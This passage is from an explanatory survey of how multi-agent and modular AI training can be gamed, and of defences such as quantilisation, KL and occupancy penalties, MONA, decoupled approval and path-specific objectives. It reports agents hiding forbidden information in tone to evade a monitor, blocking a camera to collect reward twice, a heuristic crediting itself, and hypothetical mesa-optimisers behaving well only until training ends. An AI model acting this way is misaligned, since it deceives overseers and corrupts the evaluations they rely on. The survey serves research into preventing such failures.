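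LEAD-RL's judge should be harder to fool than most, because it has the correct answer and can compare claims with the evidence. A report that argues for a wrong answer is unlikely to pass as helpful. Fabricated details are a greater risk, since the judge receives at most 8,000 characters of evidence and can't search for more. Wu and colleagues don't report how often its labels agree with people's. Open-ended tasks, such as the research assistant's reports, have no correct answer available, so the judge would have much less information to check a report against.

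### Temporary and permanent bonuses

Moonshot and the LEAD-RL researchers both accept that their local signals are unreliable and restrict what those signals can do. Moonshot's bonuses affect training for a limited time, while LEAD-RL's labels apply throughout training but can only remove credit or blame that the team's result has already assigned. In both cases the final result controls what the agents learn, although the deception example shows that this control is incomplete. Neither approach requires a local signal that agrees with G everywhere, and nobody knows how to write one for a research report.

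By contrast, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, reward parallelism with constant weights. Their model has 8 billion parameters and solves maths problems by splitting its reasoning into branches that run at the same time. Some branches handle separate parts of the problem, and others try competing approaches. Leaving out the terms for speed, the reward is −1 for a wrong answer and

2(1 + βz) − 1

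for a correct one. Here z is how far the share of text written in parallel branches lies above or below the average, in standard deviations, and β is the size of the bonus.

This bonus is also restricted, because wrong answers don't receive it. But it never expires, so the model can keep earning it by giving up some accuracy. Suppose β is 0.1 and one style of reasoning puts an unusually small share of its text in branches (z = −1) and is right 80% of the time, while another uses many branches (z = +1) and is right 66%. Their average rewards are 0.44 and 0.45, so training slightly favours the less accurate style.

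The experiments showed no such loss. With β at 0.1 for competing approaches and no penalty for slowness, average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 78.3% before reinforcement learning to 80.4%. The main results don't include reinforcement learning without a parallelism bonus, so the improvement may have come from training on correct answers.

Speed did not improve, however, because the longest path, which determines how long a user waits, grew from 14,100 to 15,700 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' acceleration ratio, which is total text divided by the longest path, still rose from 1.27 to 1.71 because the model wrote roughly 50% more text in total, most of it in parallel. Adding pointless sub-agents has the same effect in the critical-steps example, though here some of the extra text may have helped accuracy.

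Adding a penalty for long paths helped. With a smaller bonus of 0.025, the penalty shortened the longest path to 13,200 tokens and left accuracy at 79.4%. With the penalty and the original bonus of 0.1, the longest path was still 14,500 tokens, longer than before reinforcement learning. A permanent bonus can therefore work, but the developer has to balance it against a direct measure of what the parallelism is meant to achieve.

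*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a wider range of models that parallelism is a poor stand-in for speed. The researchers tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 examples of eight kinds of task, such as downloading files, finding the cause of a computer failure and searching the web. The orchestrators could not use tools themselves and had to delegate everything. The researchers measured how many sub-agents ran at once on average and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another.

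Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of sub-agents. These savings are measured against each model's own work done in sequence, so they may include time spent on unnecessary subtasks.

Kimi K2.5 also averaged only 32.8 across the eight tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 and seven of the other eight orchestrators also scored higher than Kimi. The tools, tasks and sub-agents were different from Moonshot's, so this doesn't contradict Moonshot's results. But it suggests that the habit of delegating carried over to a new setting more easily than the skill of doing it well. Gao and colleagues found that orchestrators were generally worst at combining their sub-agents' results, a skill that neither of Moonshot's bonuses rewards directly.

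### Making delegation worthwhile without a bonus

An agent can also stop delegating because its training tasks don't require it. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The main agent receives frames from across the video and can ask several sub-agents to describe shorter sections in parallel. Under standard reinforcement learning, these requests fell to nearly zero within seven training steps.

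The model could often answer the question from the overview frames alone. If it is right 70% of the time with or without sub-agents, rewarding correct answers doesn't train it to use them. A bonus for each request to a sub-agent would make the model use them again, but it would also reward requests that contribute nothing.

Yang and colleagues instead varied the number of overview frames from one question to the next. When there are too few frames to answer the question, attempts that use sub-agents succeed more often, so the ordinary reward favours them. When there are enough, the model can learn to skip the sub-agents without being penalised. Unlike a permanent or temporary bonus, this method adds no separate score for delegation that the model could exploit. Moonshot's prompts that were too large for a single agent serve the same purpose.

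The researchers also had to add a reward for correct formatting, because the model had begun to write requests that the system couldn't read. The formatting score rose from 0.13 to a peak of 0.64. Across six video benchmarks, the final system beat the original model by 7.9% on average. That figure includes the effect of training on 97,000 examples before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure the effect of varying the frames.

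Changing the tasks works only if the training tasks resemble real ones. If users' questions rarely need sub-agents, a model trained mostly on questions that do may delegate too often. ParaVT's sub-agents, unlike Moonshot's, run on the current version of the model, so they change as the main agent learns, even though training gives them no credit of their own. An update that improves the main agent's requests could therefore worsen the descriptions the sub-agents return.

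### Other ways to exploit a team's rewards

Spurious parallelism is one of five failures that Zhang found repeatedly in research on training teams of language models. The table lists the other four.

| Failure | Reward that encourages it | What happens | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | One reward shared by the whole team | An agent does little and receives the same credit as the rest | Credit for each agent's contribution |
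| Padding | A judge's score for each message | Agents write longer messages to collect partial credit | Rewarding how a debate is resolved |
| Tool spam | A reward for each successful tool call | Agents make redundant calls | Rewarding tool use only when it helps the task succeed |
| Drift between judge and policy | Verdicts from a model of the same family as the agents | Judge and agents change together until the verdicts carry little information | Checking the judge against something other than a language model |

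According to Zhang, published work has reported all five failures but has directly measured only some of them. Developers can therefore use the survey to decide what to look for, but not to learn how common each failure is.

Much like LEAD-RL, the countermeasures for padding and tool spam make the value of the local signal depend on a later result. A search that returns a page counts as a successful tool call even if nobody needed the page. If the reward also requires a correct final answer, the agent gains nothing from extra calls in a failed attempt, but it can still be rewarded for unnecessary calls in a successful one, just as Parason's model can still get its bonus for unnecessary branches.

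Drift is harder to prevent because it affects the checks that detect the other failures. LEAD-RL avoids one form of it during training by using a fixed judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a different family than the models it trains. When the system is in use, however, the trained model itself checks each report and the final answer, so any blind spot it acquires can also affect its checks. Zhang finds few methods that train a judge against a firmer standard. One exception, CriticLean, trains a critic with the help of software that checks formal mathematical proofs, but no comparable software exists for most of what a research assistant writes.

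Adding more local scores may also make a team's reward easier to exploit. Zhang observes that a reward combining the final result with scores for reasoning steps, tool use and a judge's opinion gives agents four ways to raise it, only one of which is tied to the correct answer. In the survey, methods with many such scores tend to have smaller reported gains over their own baselines than methods with few. The studies used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang treats this as a hypothesis. Researchers set the weights by hand in all the combined rewards the survey covers.

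## Limits on how hard and how far ahead a component optimises

Temporary bonuses and gated labels limit the effect of a flawed local signal during training. Developers can also leave the signal flawed and restrict the component instead, by limiting how strongly it selects for a high score, how far it departs from familiar behaviour, or how far ahead it plans.

### Pursuing a subgoal without maximising it

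Rohin Shah argued for limits of this kind in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), a post by Demski and Garrabrant. He objected that the post assumes components have their own long-term goals, which then compete. A component could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, for example, he aims to make it good and seldom thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into each sentence.

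Restricting the stair-builder's actions would solve the staircase problem. If it has its own stack of timber and a marked-out floor area, it can't use up the wood for the roof or block the front door. In the same thread, the commenter nostalgebraist describes a model that can only choose which items to show a user, and argues that even a superhuman system limited to that output couldn't do much damage.

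The strongest reply uses Shah's own example of writing a post. He suggests that he may avoid rechecking every word because that would be a new strategy, which he would judge by his overall goals. So the writer also holds wider goals and applies them when something unusual comes up. A component with only a smaller goal can't do this, so somebody else has to define "normal" for it and enforce the definition.

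Limits are harder to enforce when developers find a component by search, since it may optimise for something else. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a design can keep its subsystems weak or contained instead of fully aligned. But in the version of their post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, they write that developers can't design every subsystem explicitly and eventually have to rely on trial and error. A limit in the training objective may not carry over to what the component learns to pursue. In Garrabrant's example in the thread, a designer asks for a map of the world that is better than any slightly modified version, and the search finds a component that pursues accuracy without limit. He considers that exact failure unrealistic and expects most searches to go wrong in less orderly ways.

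*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* later argues for Shah's side. In its example, a chef who bakes a cake as one step towards a restaurant's shared goal leaves the other chefs clean plates and counter space, because almost any kitchen task needs them. But this chef knows that a shared goal exists and roughly what the others need, and a relevance score gives a retriever neither piece of information.

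Shah's objection therefore holds best for limits that developers impose from outside and can check.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of MIRI turned the idea of "normal" strategies into a precise rule called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

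A quantiliser starts from a base distribution that its developers trust, such as the drafts a writer produced before training. It ranks the possible outputs by the local score, keeps the top fraction f of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction at random. If p(y) is the base probability of output y, the new probability is

q(y) = p(y)/f for outputs in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

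Let h(y) be the harm an output does, which is never negative, and let c be the average harm under the base distribution. Then

average harm = Σ q(y)h(y) = (1/f) × Σ p(y)h(y) over the top fraction ≤ c/f

The inequality holds because adding the remaining outputs to the sum can't make it smaller. We only need to know that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which outputs are harmful.

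Suppose one in 10,000 of the writer's ordinary drafts contains an invented quotation, and each of these drafts takes 50 hours to correct. The average harm c is then 0.005 hours per draft. If the judge scores drafts with invented quotations above all others, they all fall in the top tenth (f = 0.1). Sampling from that tenth produces an invented quotation in one of every 1,000 drafts, so the average harm rises to 0.05 hours per draft, which equals c/f. A system that picks the best of 100,000 drafts would publish an invented quotation almost every time.

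Picking the best of n drafts has a similar guarantee. The winner can't do more harm than all n drafts together, so the average harm is at most nc. But quantilisation gets a higher score for the same guarantee. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random draft from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten averages 1.54. Quantilisation takes about the same computation, because a system that knows the cutoff score needs ten drafts on average to pass it.

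No rule that relies only on c can do better. If a rule raised some output's probability to more than 1/f times its base value, and only that output was harmful, the average harm would exceed c/f. To guarantee c/f against every possible kind of harm, a rule therefore has to keep every output within 1/f times its base probability. Under that cap, a quantiliser gets the highest average score because it puts as much probability as possible on the top-scoring outputs.

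The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 5% of ordinary drafts contain invented quotations, up to half of the top tenth may contain them. Quantilisation also can't find outputs that the base distribution almost never produces without weakening the guarantee. To reach a solution that turns up once in a million attempts, the developer has to set f near one in a million, which raises the bound on harm to about a million times c.

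### Bounds for several components

The proof covers a single output, but a pipeline may have a quantiliser at every stage. We derive the bounds for this case from the definition; they are not taken from Taylor's paper.

Let H be the harm done by the outputs of all k components together. Assume that H is never negative, and that its average is c when every component samples from its base distribution. Assume also that component i samples from the top fraction fᵢ of its base distribution for the inputs it actually receives, and that tools and users respond to a given output as they did before. Each component makes any output at most 1/fᵢ times as likely, so a complete run becomes at most 1/(f₁f₂…f_k) times as likely. Therefore

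average harm ≤ c/(f₁f₂…f_k)

With three components at f = 0.1, the bound is 1,000c, compared with 10c for one.

The research assistant could reach this bound. Suppose the top-scoring tenth of the retriever's passages exaggerate a drug's benefits, the top tenth of the writer's drafts drop hedges, and the top tenth of the checker's edits delete caveats. A report does harm only when all three happen. If the base components behave independently, one report in 1,000 is harmful, but with three quantilisers every report is. A developer who switched on one quantiliser at a time would see only one harmful report in 100.

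The bounds add if the total harm is a sum of separate harms, each depending on one component's output. If component i's average harm under its base distribution is at most cᵢ, the total is at most c₁/f₁ + c₂/f₂ + … + c_k/f_k. But the bound cᵢ has to hold for every input the component might receive, because the quantilisers upstream change which inputs are common. If the bound holds only on average over ordinary inputs, unusual inputs can make the harm scale with the product 1/(f₁f₂…f_k) again.

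| What the harm depends on | Bound for three components at f = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Each component's output separately | 10c |
| The outputs of two components together | 100c |
| The outputs of all three together | 1,000c |

The product is a worst case, and high-scoring outputs will rarely combine this badly. But it soon becomes too large to be a useful guarantee. With twenty sub-agents that each sample from the better half of their outputs, the bound is more than a million times c, and a component counts once for each time it runs.

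A developer who wants to keep the joint bound at 10c with three components can set each component's fraction to 0.46, or have the system sample from the top tenth of complete runs, ranked by a score for the whole system. Both options give up performance. In the earlier three-stage example, picking the best of 100 at every stage gave a true total of 5.32, with harm bounded at 1,000,000c. Picking the best of 100 complete runs gave 3.07, with harm bounded at 100c.

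### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

Most developers who train language models use a softer limit. They maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's outputs, where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to output y. A quantiliser caps the ratio q(y)/p(y) for every output, but the KL penalty depends only on the average of its logarithm. An output can therefore become far more likely without adding much to the penalty, as long as it stays rare.

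*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can defeat the penalty when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and training raises the share of outputs with errors above a threshold t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
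| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 15 | 0.002 |

In the last row, 99.99% of outputs are the same as before. The score has risen by 15, G has hardly changed, and the penalty is close to zero. A stricter penalty doesn't help, because a higher threshold lowers the divergence further. A quantiliser with f = 0.1 would rule out the policies in all four rows, since even the first makes the extreme outputs 100,000 times as likely as before.

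Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided it has no upper limit. This can fail if errors are not independent, even if they average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, the proxy makes errors only on middling outputs. Selecting hard for a high score then picks middling outputs with large errors, so the average true value falls back to where it started.

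To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For the larger one, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These models showed no sign of the catastrophic case, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on the true value, rather than from heavy tails.

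A score with fixed limits also excludes the catastrophic case. If a judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can change its average by at most 0.1, by Pinsker's inequality. The same limit applies to G if G is a share of accepted reports. But limiting a score can make it a worse proxy. If a trading agent's reward has a lower limit, for example, losses beyond that limit carry no extra penalty, however large they are.

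### Limiting which situations a component reaches

For a component that acts over many steps, developers also have to decide which aspect of its behaviour should stay close to the base policy. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how this fails with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so the penalty stays small, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

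They propose comparing occupancy measures instead, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the average of q/p − 1 over what the trained policy does. Chi-squared divergence penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily.

Their theorem assumes only that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. Let Δg and ΔG be the improvements in the proxy and the true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

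ΔG ≥ (1/r) × (Δg − √((1 − r²)χ²))

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward has improved by at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

This also shows how hard a quantiliser can select when developers know only the correlation. Sampling from the top fraction f gives χ² = 1/f − 1. If scores are normally distributed under the base, a calculation from the theorem gives the correlation needed to ensure that average G does not fall.

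| Fraction kept | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Top half | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 0.96 |
| Top thousandth | 0.994 |

If three components each keep the top tenth and their scores are independent, the sum of their scores needs a correlation of at least 0.995 with G for the correlation alone to rule out a fall in G. At a lower correlation, G could fall but won't necessarily.

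Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four simulated environments and on a chat model. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. For single chat responses, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the penalties differ only in which divergence they use.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
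|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not reported |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised average speed on the motorway but left other drivers stuck. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy everywhere, recovering 86% of the possible gain in glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The difference between the two penalties on chat responses was smaller than the variation between training runs.

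The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer who can't measure G has to choose the strength some other way. The theorem suggests multiplying the proxy's standard deviation by √(1 − r²), which still requires estimating the correlation r. In the experiments, the occupancy penalty was less sensitive to the choice of strength.

### Stopping before the proxy turns

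Developers can also limit optimisation by ending training early. If they can measure G, they can stop when it peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to work out when to stop without measuring G.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. Each reward function then corresponds to a direction, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two differ. Training moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a boundary, for example because the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then continues along the boundary, at an angle to the proxy's direction. This angle grows with each boundary that training meets, and training may eventually start to reduce the true reward.

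Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. For a given θ, developers can check this from the proxy alone, because the condition fails exactly when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the maximum rate. If they believe θ is 30 degrees, they should stop when the gain per unit of movement falls below half the maximum rate.

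Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even though most would still be rising.

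The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the true angle is larger than this limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements. Developers would have to repeat the estimate after other components change, as with any check of agreement with G.

### Rewarding each step on its own

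Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward fell less for agents trained to look less far ahead. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is a training method based on short-sightedness.

Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with later rewards, an agent can learn a multi-step hack, in which an early step earns nothing by itself but makes a later one pay off. MONA credits a step only with

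immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent can still learn to do things that take many steps, but only when the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the code then passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the code's score to the reward for the test-writing step, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards that step with the test score alone, which is 0.9 in both cases.

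The researchers gave both methods exactly the same rewards. The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for learning.)

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct decision in every case, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it in 70%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more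 doubt, which the monitor rarely penalised. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and was about as good as an agent can achieve without using nationality.

The monitor seems to have contributed little to either result. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still used the hidden code.

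The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push both boxes in and earn the point twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, they found a planning distance that gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

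### What short-sightedness costs

MONA agents earn less of the measured reward almost by definition, since they don't optimise for its total. When the reward is accurate, this is a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

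The method also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues leave open how small that is for very capable systems.

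The source of the approval was critical. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to it. Looking only one step ahead gave no protection because the approval already included the outcome.

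This conflicts with methods such as Optimas and C3, which base a component's reward on what happens downstream. Both would reward a loan summary for secretly conveying nationality if that raised G. An overseer's own prediction would reward it only if the overseer noticed the code and valued its effect. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who relied on a prediction market might approve the summary without knowing why, because traders could spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

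Developers have good reason to train on outcomes when they trust G more than their own foresight, as they might for maths problems with known answers. For the research assistant, they could instead train the retriever on an expert's opinion of its passages, given before the writer starts the report. The expert would miss some passages that prove useful only later, but the retriever would not be rewarded for passages that help only by leading the writer to please the judge.

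## Components that influence their own evaluation

A limit on optimisation gives little protection when a component can influence its own evaluation. The easiest way to score well may then be to alter the evaluator, its records or the beliefs it relies on, and better scoring criteria don't remove that option.

### A heuristic that credited itself

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a Worth, a number measuring how valuable it had proved. In *EURISKO*, Douglas Lenat (1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, about as high as the scale went. He couldn't see why at first, but then found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

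The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have altered any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

EURISKO exploited a different kind of flaw when it designed fleets for a space-battle game. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The organisers could remove such loopholes by rewriting the rules, which they did change for later tournaments. But H59 altered the record that its score came from, so a better definition of Worth would not have stopped it.

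Protected code is still a sensible first step wherever a score comes from a log, a test file or a counter. It isn't enough when the evaluator has to read what the component writes, because the component can use that text to influence the evaluator.

### When one subsystem outgrows another

Demski and Garrabrant use a deliberately crude model of an agent to explain why this problem is hard to avoid. They start from the premise that an agent has to build its thinking out of parts. In their model, an epistemic subsystem tries to hold accurate beliefs and an instrumental subsystem acts. The instrumental subsystem can't observe its success directly, so it relies on the epistemic subsystem's beliefs to track how well it is doing. It can therefore improve its apparent success by changing either the world or those beliefs. If it becomes much more capable than the epistemic subsystem, changing the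 beliefs may be easier.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". But the argument can also work if the subsystems have no goals of their own, as long as some process favours whatever scores well. That was enough in the case of Eurisko's heuristic H59, which had no intent to deceive.

Suppose the research assistant's honest drafts pass the checker 70% of the time, and drafts with invented evidence pass unless the checker detects the invention. If the checker detects half of the inventions, honest drafts pass more often (70% against 50%). If the writer gets better at inventing evidence and the detection rate falls to 20%, drafts with invented evidence pass 80% of the time. The checker may still catch as many honest mistakes as before, so a test on ordinary drafts would not reveal the change.

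Demski and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of robustness. A system is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on such a balance, robust to scaling up if it still behaves well as it gets better at optimising, and robust to scaling down if a weaker version fails safely. A stronger evaluator isn't always an improvement. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Training can fail if either gets too strong, because no useful signal remains.

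### Components with goals of their own

So far, the designer has chosen each component's objective. But a search can turn up a program that is itself an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimiser. They explain why its goal is likely to differ from the designer's.

The original search keeps a program only if it helps on the examples the search checks. Repeating the whole search would save no work, so the program has to pursue something easier. Its goal will probably be a useful rule of thumb that differs from the original goal in other situations. A search for ways to make pizza, for example, might produce a component that values kneading dough. In use, the component will meet situations that training didn't include, and a capable one may exploit even small differences between the two goals.

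A mesa-optimiser might also recognise the process that selects it. It could then score well only to be selected, and change its behaviour once it finds signs that training is over.

Testing can't fully rule this out. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should print only 1s, some of which print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay before a 0 grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no practical amount of testing is enough.

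This result assumes that nobody can learn anything from reading the program, and it gives no estimate of how often a search would produce a deceptive one. Demski and Garrabrant's real-world case is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. This example shows that such a mismatch can occur, but it is only one case.

### How far ordinary engineering goes

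The commenter on the original post who described a model that only chooses items to show a user also objected more broadly that engineers constantly work with proxies that differ from their real goals, and often manage without new theory. They can limit the damage by restricting, from outside the model, what its outputs can affect. On this view, only very intelligent subsystems might pose a new problem, and even these may be easier to contain than an agent that acts directly on the world.

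Another commenter replied that the difficulty comes from giving a subsystem less than the full objective, so it exists at any level of intelligence. If the goal is well defined and the proxy's errors are random, engineers can correct for those errors by estimating the true value from the score. They have no similar correction for a wrong causal model or an adversary.

The objection is right about many components, and Lenat's protected code is an example of such engineering. But even a model that only chooses what to show its users can change what they like, and their clicks then determine its score. A simulation described below shows this happening in a recommendation system.

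### Taking feedback from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the reward signal is too high there, the agent never receives evidence against it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves that even an agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible if it has no way to learn which states have a corrupt signal.

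One remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings the agent takes there.

| Feedback | Reading taken in state 1 | Reading taken in state 2 | Possible true values (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
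| Decoupled | The values are (0, 1) | The values are (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other values would mean that both states were corrupt. But if the two readings had disagreed, the agent could not have known which to trust. To guarantee the right answer, the agent must be able to observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With more than 2q observations, a majority vote is always correct.

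By the same reasoning, if at most one of the research assistant's graders can be wrong, three graders are enough. But three graders offer little protection if they are copies of one judge model, because a draft that exploits a weakness in that model will mislead all of them. Without a limit on q, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every reading is wrong in the same way.

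*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a training method. At each step, the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Training uses only this rating.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The policy currently tampers half the time.

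| The supervisor rates | Average rating of honest work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent carries out | 1 | 10 |
| An independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so honest work stays 1 point ahead. It would keep that lead however often the agent tampered. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering, which is why Uesato and colleagues describe the method as robust to relative scale.

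In REALab, a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The experiment used artificial ratings that correctly reflected each action's long-term value. A human supervisor would have to predict that value, as in MONA.

The proof also requires tampering to change every rating by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only when the supervisor was rating the tampering action, it would average 5 and honest work would average 1. This is a serious limitation for language models, because a persuasive draft influences any judge who reads it, whichever draft the system publishes.

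### Leaving the evaluator out of the objective

Designers can also stop an agent from benefiting when it influences its evaluator. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the mechanism that calculates the agent's reward.

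Like an ordinary objective, a path-specific objective counts the paths by which an action can affect the reward, except those that run through the delicate part. The designer scores an action by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. A path-specific agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short route. If both agents' behaviour were scored with a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent would score −1 and the path-specific agent would score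 1, even though its objective doesn't include the penalty.

Difference rewards also use a default action, but they rank choices exactly as G does, so manipulating the graders raises a difference reward whenever it raises G. A path-specific objective is designed to depart from that ranking.

Suppose the research assistant's checker keeps notes between reports, and the writer can add to them. Replacing a weak source raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to 70%, while adding a note that tells the checker to trust the writer raises it to 90%. If the designer scores both actions using the notes the checker would have had without the writer's additions, replacing the source still scores 70%, but adding the note scores only 60%.

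Farquhar and his co-authors tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked on an article visited more often. The method reduced the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still changed, as they did even with random recommendations.

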